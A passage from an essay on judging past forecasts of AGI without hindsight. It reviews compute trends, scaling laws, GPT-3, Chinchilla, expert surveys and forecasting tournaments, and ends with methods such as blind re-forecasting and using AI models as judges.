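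In both cases the court could point to a specific flaw that people could have seen at the time, and to a remedy that already existed. The same requirement works for AI. Even if the experts of 2016 turn out to have been wrong about AGI, a critic still has to identify the mistake in their reasoning and show that someone could have found it with the methods available then.

Well before 2016, officials had at least one plausible reason to doubt expert opinion on AGI dates. Governments asked AI researchers for forecasts because the researchers knew how to build AI, but being able to build a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, which found that they predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. But officials couldn't tell from this whether to move the dates earlier or later,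 because researchers who are poor at forecasting may put AGI too near or too far away. Most earlier predictions had put it too near.

Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when they took their views from one another, as Jervis found in the case of Iraq. A reviewer should ask how many of them had studied the timing of AGI for themselves. Ten researchers who each worked through the evidence and reached the same estimate deserve more weight than a hundred who repeated their colleagues' views.

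It also helps to judge the official separately from the experts. A minister may have acted reasonably in trusting leading experts who reasoned badly. The minister would then not be to blame, but the government would still have good reason to change how it gets advice. If nobody could have found the mistake with the methods of the time, nobody deserves blame for it, and a standard under which someone is still at fault would rely on hindsight.

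In 2016 the White House already had a tool available comparable to the tug owners' radio. Müller and Bostrom had asked experts for probabilities, and the National Science and Technology Council wrote that such surveys are most useful when repeated often enough to show changes in opinion. It also suggested forecasting tournaments with financial incentives for accuracy. That others made the same mistake is therefore a weaker excuse for later US officials than for those in 2016. An official who in 2020 still relied on a general impression that AGI was decades away would have to explain why nobody had collected the figures.

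## Rebuilding the evidence of 2018 to 2022: scaling laws, GPT-3 and compute trends

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers measured how fast developers were adding computing power and how much their models improved as a result, so an official in 2020 had more to go on than a general impression of AI. Other researchers disputed some of these measurements at the time, and later work corrected several more. Although the models are long out of date, a reviewer needs to know what officials could have read in those years to judge what they should have believed.

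### Rules for a dated evidence record

A dated evidence record lists what was public or available to officials on a given day, including conflicting evidence. For each item, it gives the date, the finding and what a careful reader could have concluded from it.

The reviewer should use the text that was public at the time, because authors revise their work. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), published on 16 May, now gives a doubling time of 3.4 months for the computing power used in the largest AI training runs, compared with two years under Moore's law, the long-running trend in the power of computer chips. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the next day, preserves the original sentence, which gave 3.5 months and 18 months. Over three years, changing the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months raises the growth from about 1,250-fold to about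 1,500-fold. In 2019 OpenAI also added a section on the years before 2012, with advice to policymakers about research funding, which nobody could have read in 2018.

The record should also note who could have read each item. A result a company kept to itself can't count against a minister, and a technical paper counts for less than a summary written for policymakers. OpenAI's analysis was easy to find, since the Synced news report *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) carried the main figure a day later. OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a long technical paper in May 2020, and a short plain account followed in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), whose intended readers included policymakers. By March 2021, even an official who read no technical papers could have known about the model. The Index dates GPT-3 to July 2020, two months after the paper, so reviewers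 should take dates from the original source where they can.

The record of 2018 to 2022 needs contrary evidence, including the doubts that authors expressed about their own results, because a record of only the papers that led to today's language models would make the outcome look obvious.

The record for a given year excludes later corrections, even when they are right. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), for example, reanalysed an influential 2022 paper and disputed some of its estimates and margins of error. It belongs in the record for 2024, but an official in 2022 could not have taken it into account. Later corrections can still show how far the best evidence of the time could mislead a careful reader.

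### The growth of training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model. OpenAI measured it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, was trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. OpenAI estimated its training compute by multiplying the chips' top speed by 5.5 days and assuming that they had run at a third of that speed on average. The result was about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, and a direct count of the calculations gave nearly the same answer. OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that taught itself the board game Go, was about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, roughly 300,000 times as much.

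The doubling time of 3.4 months came from a line fitted to 15 such systems, and it amounts to growth of roughly tenfold a year. Chips had become faster, but most of the growth came from developers paying to use more of them at once, so money was the obvious limit. OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so it saw room for several more years of growth. The company wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term, and it urged policymakers to begin work on safety and misuse. It also warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last. OpenAI had published its calculations, so even an official who distrusted the company could check them.

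Nearly four years later, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 123 systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They separated out a group of very large models that began to appear in late 2015. These models started with much more compute, but it doubled only about every ten months. Sevilla and colleagues chose the group's members by judgement and were not confident that it was a distinct group.

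OpenAI's figure was a fair description of the years it covered. The larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months for the same years, so the two groups disagree mainly about what happened next. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, had already pointed out that the trend had broken. The compute used in the largest training runs had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, depending on the estimate. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required training a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

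Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth over a few years. Growth over three years is 2^(36/d), where d is the doubling time in months. A doubling time of 3.4 months gives growth of about 1,500-fold, while six months gives 64-fold.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, present text | 3.4 months | about 1,500-fold |
| OpenAI, as first published | 3.5 months | about 1,250-fold |
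| Sevilla and colleagues, since 2010 | about 6 months | 64-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large models | about 10 months | about 12-fold |
| Lyzhov, largest models after 2018 | over 2 years | less than 3-fold |

People had doubted the compute trend from the start, and it could support either a relaxed view or an alarmed one. Carey (2018) asked in July of that year, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, what would happen if experiments kept growing so fast. *On AI and Compute*, an online post, describes his disagreement with Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, who thought the trend implied little, partly because the growth would soon have to stop. Carey proposed a milestone, the compute needed to run a human brain for 18 years, reasoning that a program that used that much compute as well as a brain does might match an 18-year-old. The post concludes that AI projects would comfortably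 pass this milestone before the growth ended.

The cost objection grew stronger after GPT-3. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months and hardware did not improve, a single training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion by 2024. It concluded that nobody could safely extrapolate the trend. Sevilla and colleagues also list two formal studies that raised similar doubts. Thompson and colleagues argued in 2020 that AI's demand for compute was outgrowing improvements in hardware, and Lohn and Musser wrote in early 2022 that a slowdown might already have begun.

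An official who in 2018 treated another 1,500-fold rise by 2021 as certain would have been excessive even on the evidence available that year, because OpenAI had said that the past trend could not show whether the rise would continue. Planning for the possibility would have been reasonable. An official who dismissed the trend because budgets are finite had a good argument about the long run but not about the next year or two, since the largest runs were still cheap by the standards of governments and big companies.

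### What the scaling laws measured

More compute matters only if it makes models better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), published in January 2020, reported tests of this at OpenAI. Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. A model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 5 per cent would have a loss of about 3, and at 13.5 per cent the loss would be about 2.

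The researchers trained models with as few as 768 parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and as many as 1.5 billion. The training text came from web pages that users of the site Reddit had linked to and approved of, and the amount ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Changing a model's shape, for instance by giving it more layers and making each one narrower, barely affected the loss. Loss depended mostly on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute. When the researchers plotted loss against any one of these on logarithmic scales, with enough of the other two, the points fell close to a straight line. A relationship of this kind is called a power law, and a scaling law is the formula fitted to it. For compute the formula was:

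L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute if developers allocate it optimally, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.891, a reduction of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

Because the exponent is small, the predicted loss also differs less between the compute trends than the compute itself does. If the formula held, 1,500-fold growth in compute would cut the loss by about 31 per cent and 64-fold growth would cut it by about 19 per cent, so an official who had the doubling time badly wrong would have been much less wrong about loss.

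Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening and wrote that larger models would continue to perform better. But they also calculated that their scaling laws had to fail eventually. They recommended spending most new compute on bigger models and little on more text, and a model trained this way would at some point run short of text to learn from. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and called that many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Someone who read both papers in the summer of 2020 would have had a specific, published reason to expect the laws to fail not far beyond GPT-3.

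No one had a theory of why the law held, either. Kaplan and colleagues hoped someone would find one, but according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) the reason was still unclear five years later. Hestness and colleagues had already reported predictable scaling across several kinds of task in 2017. Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues extended the law to images, video and mathematics, which made it less likely to be a quirk of English text. Without a theory, however, forecasters had little basis for predicting where the law would stop holding.

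### The step from lower loss to useful ability

Nobody could tell from an 11 per cent fall in loss what new abilities a model would have. A language model can lower its loss by learning which surnames are common, where a quotation usually ends or how to add two numbers. All of these help it predict text, but only some would matter to an employer or a defence ministry.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to investigate whether lower loss would improve performance on language tasks, and that smooth progress on loss might hide sudden changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, where a smooth total does not show which inventions contributed to it.

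To forecast AGI from these results, an official in early 2020 would have needed to believe that developers would keep paying for more compute, that the loss would keep falling, that lower loss would produce useful abilities, and that those abilities would eventually cover the full range of cognitive tasks. The scaling laws were strong evidence that the loss would keep falling, at least for a while, but they offered almost no evidence on the other steps.

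### What GPT-3 could and could not do

GPT-3 was the first large test of whether lower loss led to useful ability. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. This took about 3.15 × 10²³ calculations, or some 3,640 petaflop/s-days, by Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter for each token. OpenAI also trained seven smaller models for comparison. The loss continued to follow the power law, with only small deviations, across a further hundredfold increase in compute.

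At the time, developers usually adapted a language model to each task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of examples. OpenAI did not fine-tune GPT-3. In what it called the few-shot setting, it put worked examples in the model's input, typically 10 to 100, and then asked for the next answer.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% |
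| TriviaQA: answer general knowledge questions | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| SuperGLUE: a set of eight language tests | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| QuAC: answer questions in a conversation about a text | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE: reading questions from high school English exams | 46.8% | 90.0% |
| WiC: decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% (chance is 50%) | 76.1% |

Most of the earlier systems had been fine-tuned for the test in question, so some of GPT-3's scores were respectable even when they were lower. It also correctly answered 65.2 per cent of a set of analogy questions from the American college entrance exam, on which applicants had averaged 57 per cent. When about 80 people tried to tell its short news articles from real ones, they were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

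Arithmetic is an example of an ability that appeared abruptly as models grew. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit sums right and less than 10 per cent of anything harder. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right and 80.2 per cent of the three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit addition problems in their test and found only 0.8 per cent of them, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. The smooth fall in the loss had not indicated that arithmetic would improve so sharply at 175 billion parameters.

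GPT-3 could not spell words backwards. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and in longer passages it became incoherent or contradicted itself. On ANLI, a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller models scored no better than chance. On the test's last round, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best system. Readers could see that result as a failure or as the start of an upward trend, depending on how sceptical they were.

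Readers also had reason to discount some of the scores. GPT-3 was trained on a huge sample of the internet that contained parts of the tests. OpenAI tried to remove the overlap, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore scored GPT-3 again on only the questions that did not seem to overlap with the training data. Most results hardly changed, and they flagged the two that they thought the overlap might have improved.

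"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also contains one of the clearest statements of doubt from 2020. It says that scaling up pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits" and that developers would probably have to add something else, such as learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or images. It also notes that GPT-3 had needed far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

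### How people received GPT-3

Shortly before GPT-3 appeared, Bisk and colleagues argued that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward". They based this partly on the LAMBADA test, where doubling the size of the best model had raised the score by only 1.5 percentage points. Brown and colleagues responded directly with GPT-3's results on the same test, which beat the previous record by 8 points without worked examples and by 18 with them. This removed one piece of evidence for diminishing returns but did not address the critics' broader claim that a model which learns only from text lacks experience of the world. Brown and colleagues cited that claim among their own reasons for expecting limits.

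The writer Gwern Branwen gave the most enthusiastic reading in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that simple learning methods are sufficient for AGI when applied at a large enough scale. Branwen had expected the gains to shrink by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters, and was surprised that they had not. He argued that models with trillions of parameters were affordable, and that AI researchers' forecasts deserved little trust because the researchers could not explain why GPT-3 was possible. But he could not say what real abilities each further drop in loss would bring. Branwen has kept revising the essay, so a strict record would need a copy saved in 2020.

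Branwen also wrote that the paper had met with "remarkably little interest from researchers", and that many of them thought it absurd to spend much more on scaling. By the following winter, people were more curious. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* described the "surprising behavior" that came with scale, and added that GPT-3 beat specialised models on some tasks but not all.

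After May 2020, an official could no longer cite stalled LAMBADA scores as a reason to expect larger models to disappoint. But the people who had built GPT-3 expected scaling alone to eventually stop producing gains, so an official who shared that doubt agreed with well-informed people.

### How Chinchilla corrected the 2020 evidence

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times as much text. Brown and colleagues followed this advice and trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

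Hoffmann and colleagues reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022) that the advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore be about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on four times as much text. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

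Chinchilla was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter. At that ratio, GPT-3's compute would have trained a model of roughly 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By this reckoning, GPT-3 was more than three times too large and was trained on less than a third as much text as it should have been.

One cause of the error was how Kaplan and colleagues trained their models. In most runs, the adjustments to the model shrank to zero only at the end of 250,000 steps. A loss measured partway through such a run is worse than the same model could have reached on a schedule designed to end there, and this distorted the comparison between model size and amount of text. A careful reader in January 2020 had one hint of a problem, because Kaplan and colleagues mentioned that Hestness and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2017, with the amount of text growing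 faster than the model.

The 2020 evidence therefore understated what developers could achieve with a given amount of compute, since those who followed it got a weaker model than that compute allowed. The correction also weakened the argument that scaling would soon break down. According to Kaplan and colleagues, a model needs training text in proportion to its size raised to the power of 0.74, or it will start to memorise instead of learning general patterns. The amount of text they advised using grew too slowly to meet this need. Under the corrected rule, model size grows with the square root of compute, so the text needed grows as compute to the power of 0.37, while the text used grows as compute to the power of 0.5. The shortage they had predicted no longer follows, although developers still have to find the text.

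An official who relied on the scaling laws in 2020 would have underestimated what each unit of compute could achieve, but would not have been at fault, because nobody had yet published the correction. Relying on OpenAI's compute trend would have led an official to overestimate how much compute developers would use. A critic who corrects only the first error will make officials look later than they were, and one who corrects only the second will make the alarm of those years look more excessive than it was.

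### Measurement problems that remained in 2026

Forecasters still lack good data on how compute translates into useful ability. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence behind forecasts of AI progress, using a sample of 62 systems. Costa set a cut-off date of 12 August 2026 and recorded each release, result and correction as a separate dated event, much as in a dated evidence record.

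Disclosure has worsened since 2020. Brown and colleagues published enough about GPT-3 for any reader to calculate its training compute. In Costa's sample, 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose parameters the developer keeps private, have no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. All 35 open systems have an estimate, but none has a time horizon score from METR, an organisation that tests AI. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes half the time. Only seven systems have both figures, too few to establish how compute relates to ability.

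METR revised its time-horizon test, and Costa compared seven systems that had taken both versions. A tenfold gap between two systems on the old version corresponded to about a sixteenfold gap on the new one, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 25. Anyone who joins old and new scores in a single curve may mistake a change in the test for a change in AI. METR also supplied 73 per cent of the substantive measurements in the sample, so a flaw in its methods would affect most of the evidence.

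Costa asks forecasters to state exactly what they are predicting, which version of a test they used, how many systems have all the relevant measurements, and how well the method would have predicted the past. Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. The sample omits some systems and covers only public evidence. Developers may know much more, and so may a government that has persuaded them to share what they know. This is another reason for a record to note who could have read which evidence.

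### The record from 2018 to 2022

A reviewer judging an official as of a particular day should use only the rows dated on or before that day. The first row gives the doubling time as OpenAI originally published it.

| Date | Finding | What it supported then | What people disputed or doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | OpenAI: compute for the largest training runs doubles every 3.5 months | Preparing for much larger models within a few years | How long anyone could afford such growth |
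| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues: ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11% | Larger models would go on predicting text better | Whether lower loss meant useful ability, and where the law would fail |
| Early 2020 | Bisk and colleagues: doubling model size barely helped on LAMBADA | Scale alone was reaching diminishing returns | GPT-3 overturned the LAMBADA result within months |
| May 2020 | Brown and colleagues: GPT-3 does many tasks from a few examples | Scale could produce new abilities without new methods | Failures on reading and comparison, test questions in the training text, and limits to pure text prediction |
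| 2020 | Thompson and colleagues: demand for compute is outgrowing hardware | Expecting progress to slow | Whether spending or better methods could make up the difference |
| March 2021 | *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*: a plain summary of GPT-3 | Officials without technical staff could know of it | GPT-3 led on some tasks but not all |
| 2021 | Lyzhov: less than one doubling of the largest runs since 2018 | Dropping the 3.5-month trend | Whether the pause would last |
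| February 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues: compute doubles about every six months | Expecting fast growth, but far slower than OpenAI's figure | Whether the largest models followed a slower trend of their own |
| March 2022 | Hoffmann and colleagues: developers had made models too large for the text they used | Expecting more ability from the same compute | Whether developers could find enough text |

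## Finding out what competent forecasters believed at the time

A dated record shows what officials could have read, but careful people can read the same papers and expect different things. A reviewer also needs to know what competent people concluded at the time. The best source is a forecast of the same event that someone else wrote at the time, before the outcome was known, because hindsight can't have shaped it, whereas a reviewer reconstructing a forecast in 2026 can never be sure of avoiding hindsight.

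A forecast can be a useful comparison even if officials never saw it. The White House could not have read the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, but the researchers who answered it knew much the same things as the officials, and their answers show how specialists interpreted that year's evidence.

### Surveys of AI researchers

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and about a fifth replied. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a harder target than most definitions of AGI. Surveys with very similar questions followed in 2022 and in autumn 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part.

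Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compared the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The last column below gives an estimate of the chance by 2036, the end date of the White House forecast, based on a straight line between the 10 and 50 per cent dates.

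| Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | about 22% |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | about 19% |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | about 28% |

Researchers who answered the 2016 question about automating every occupation gave it only a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2036. The two wordings give a range of 10 to 22 per cent, compared with 5 to 20 per cent on the fairest reading of the White House letter. Its signatories were perhaps slightly more sceptical than the average researcher.

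Researchers hardly changed their minds over the next six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, a few months before GPT-3, in which researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date later, from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. By the 2022 survey, GPT-3 was two years old and most of the scaling evidence was public, yet the date for an even chance was only one year earlier than in 2016. That date moved 13 years earlier over the next year, when companies released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and several rivals.

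An official who said in early 2022 that AGI was decades away agreed with the typical researcher. In late 2023, researchers gave an even chance of AGI by 2047, which was more than two decades off, so the same statement would still have matched that date. But it would have left out the 10 per cent chance they gave of AGI by 2027, which matters more to a government deciding whether to prepare.

The surveys are an imperfect standard because the answers depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put the even chance 17 years away, while those given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away. Answers to the question about occupations put it in 2116, down from 2164 the year before. A reviewer should compare an official's forecast with the answers to several wordings, and call it out of line only if it falls outside the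 range of those answers.

The question's wording stayed the same, so it can't explain the 13-year shift. But it is hard to say what the researchers had learned that justified it. Their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Some of those dates were still far too late. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years. By the summer of 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) was describing dozens of theorems that AI had proved.

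### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

Researchers can check some forecasts of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, within a year, much sooner than they can check a forecast of AGI by 2060. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

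One of the four was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system then scored 6.9 per cent. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but the result was 50.3 per cent (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, they expected 57.1 per cent and the best system reached about 68. Both results were far above the range the forecasters had thought likely. AI also improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly than they expected at classifying images altered to fool it.

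Google published its score of 50.3 per cent on MATH on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if the contest had closed a day earlier, the same forecast of 12.7 per cent would have looked too optimistic. The forecasters had also predicted a score of just over 50 per cent for June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly bold at the time. AI reached that level three years earlier than they predicted.

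Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made the forecasters look more certain than they were. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose software had no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3 per cent even by 2026. Steinhardt thought the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person had called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But he had no dated forecasts from researchers, so his view of how they would have done was a guess.

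A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested that forecasters could have looked at how scores had risen on earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of the paper that introduced it. Anyone who had collected such histories in 2021 would have known that scores on a new benchmark can jump, and would have given a higher probability to a large rise on MATH. The commenter admitted to reasoning after the event, but the LAMBADA figures were public in 2021, so the criticism doesn't depend on the outcome. The forecasters should have been less certain, but that is a milder fault than failing to predict that MATH scores would reach 50 per cent.

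### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test ran from June to October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast dangers from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were superforecasters, who had strong records on many kinds of questions, and others were experts in these subjects. The tournament had four stages and rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy, so that people who disagreed would try to change each other's minds. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

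By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four were about AI's performance on tests and competitions. One was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

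| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error than one, but they aren't four independent tests, because the same improvements in language models probably raised all the scores. The participants underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and they expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

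Suppose an official had written in October 2022 that AI had a 5 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. That estimate lies between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so the official was not unusually slow, and on the *Bolam* test a responsible body of opinion would have supported it. But both groups underestimated AI, so agreeing with them shows ordinary competence rather than accuracy. An official who said 40 per cent was not necessarily wiser. That estimate would have been far above those of both groups, and the reviewer would need to see the reasons for it before giving credit for the result.

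### Whether an official could have known whom to follow

Domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI results, but the evidence available in 2022 did not clearly show that officials should listen to the experts. Tetlock's work had shown that experts often forecast badly in their own fields, and Steinhardt believed in July 2022 that AI researchers were worse at forecasting their own field than the professional forecasters he had paid.

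A year later, Steinhardt had changed his mind about AI researchers as forecasters. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked the public forecasting site Metaculus and himself roughly equal first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters had given only a 5 per cent chance that MATH scores would pass 55 per cent in 2024, because they had failed to predict Google's result. Steinhardt suspected that his earlier low opinion of researchers had come from casual conversations, and that they did better when they had to write down numbers and had something to gain from being right.

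He based his ranking on two benchmarks. The tournament's questions had not yet resolved, so he used newer Metaculus forecasts in place of results. The outcomes later confirmed that the experts were ahead, but an official in autumn 2022 had neither the ranking nor the outcomes.

That official could, however, have read Steinhardt's first report, which was public by July 2022 and showed that paid forecasters had badly underestimated progress in language and mathematics. At least one tournament participant cited it as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". From then on, an official who relied on such forecasts should have considered that they might be too low again. Some information was still unavailable to the official, though. Another participant stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

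Combining forecasts from superforecasters and experts was a sensible choice for an official who could not tell which group was better. Across the 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups when the experts answered questions in their own fields. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or rare events that did not happen.

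The groups remained far apart on AGI itself. Superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and experts 9 per cent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Short-run accuracy in the tournament had no clear relation to people's views of long-run risk, so the experts' better benchmark results are not a clear reason to prefer their AGI forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise notes that the field has few resolved forecasts by which to judge anyone's AGI dates. An official in 2022 could fairly have told ministers that competent people put the chance at anywhere from 1 to 9 per cent, but would have struggled to justify reporting only the lower figure.

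Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through X and its own monthly newsletter, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exact on two of five benchmarks. It was too low on two others, including a cybersecurity test where they expected 62 per cent and the best system reached 82. On a programming test it was too high, at 88 per cent against a result of 80.9. They underestimated the revenue of three AI companies by nearly half and overestimated public concern about AI. An official in 2025 who had raised every forecast to correct for the errors of 2022 would have overshot on some of these questions.

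### Asking judges who don't know the outcome

Often nobody else made a dated forecast of the event an official was predicting. The reviewer can try blind re-forecasting, which develops Fischhoff's 1974 suggestion that people who do not know the outcome should judge a disguised case. One person assembles the dated evidence and removes anything that reveals what happened next. Several judges read it and estimate the probability of the event by the official's date. If the official's figure falls within the spread of their estimates, the charge that the forecast was late or excessive looks weak. If it falls well outside, the reviewer should ask whether the official knew something the judges did not.

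AI is a difficult subject for this method, because almost anyone able to assess a paper on scaling laws knows what followed it. Disguising the paper doesn't help much, since a specialist who reads about a language model with 175 billion parameters will recognise GPT-3. For *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict 100 advances in AI research that had mostly already happened, and told them to skip any they recognised. Their judgements of whether an advance would occur were correct 73 per cent of the time, against 52.5 per cent for the older model GPT-4o with the same evidence. Wu and colleagues accept that some participants may still have half-remembered the papers. Letting judges skip what they recognise may work for a single obscure result, but it can't work for the general pace of AI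 since 2020, because every judge already knows about it.

### AI models as judges

To judge an official's forecast without hindsight, an AI model would need training data that ends before the forecast was made, but the models that forecast well enough to be worth considering were trained on text describing what happened in AI between 2020 and 2025. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several of these models were statistically level with superforecasters on questions about future events, although the comparison used superforecaster predictions last collected in 2024.

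Telling such a model to ignore what it knows about later events only partly works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The models did better on events they had already read about in training than on events after their training ended, and the instruction removed only 48 per cent of that advantage.

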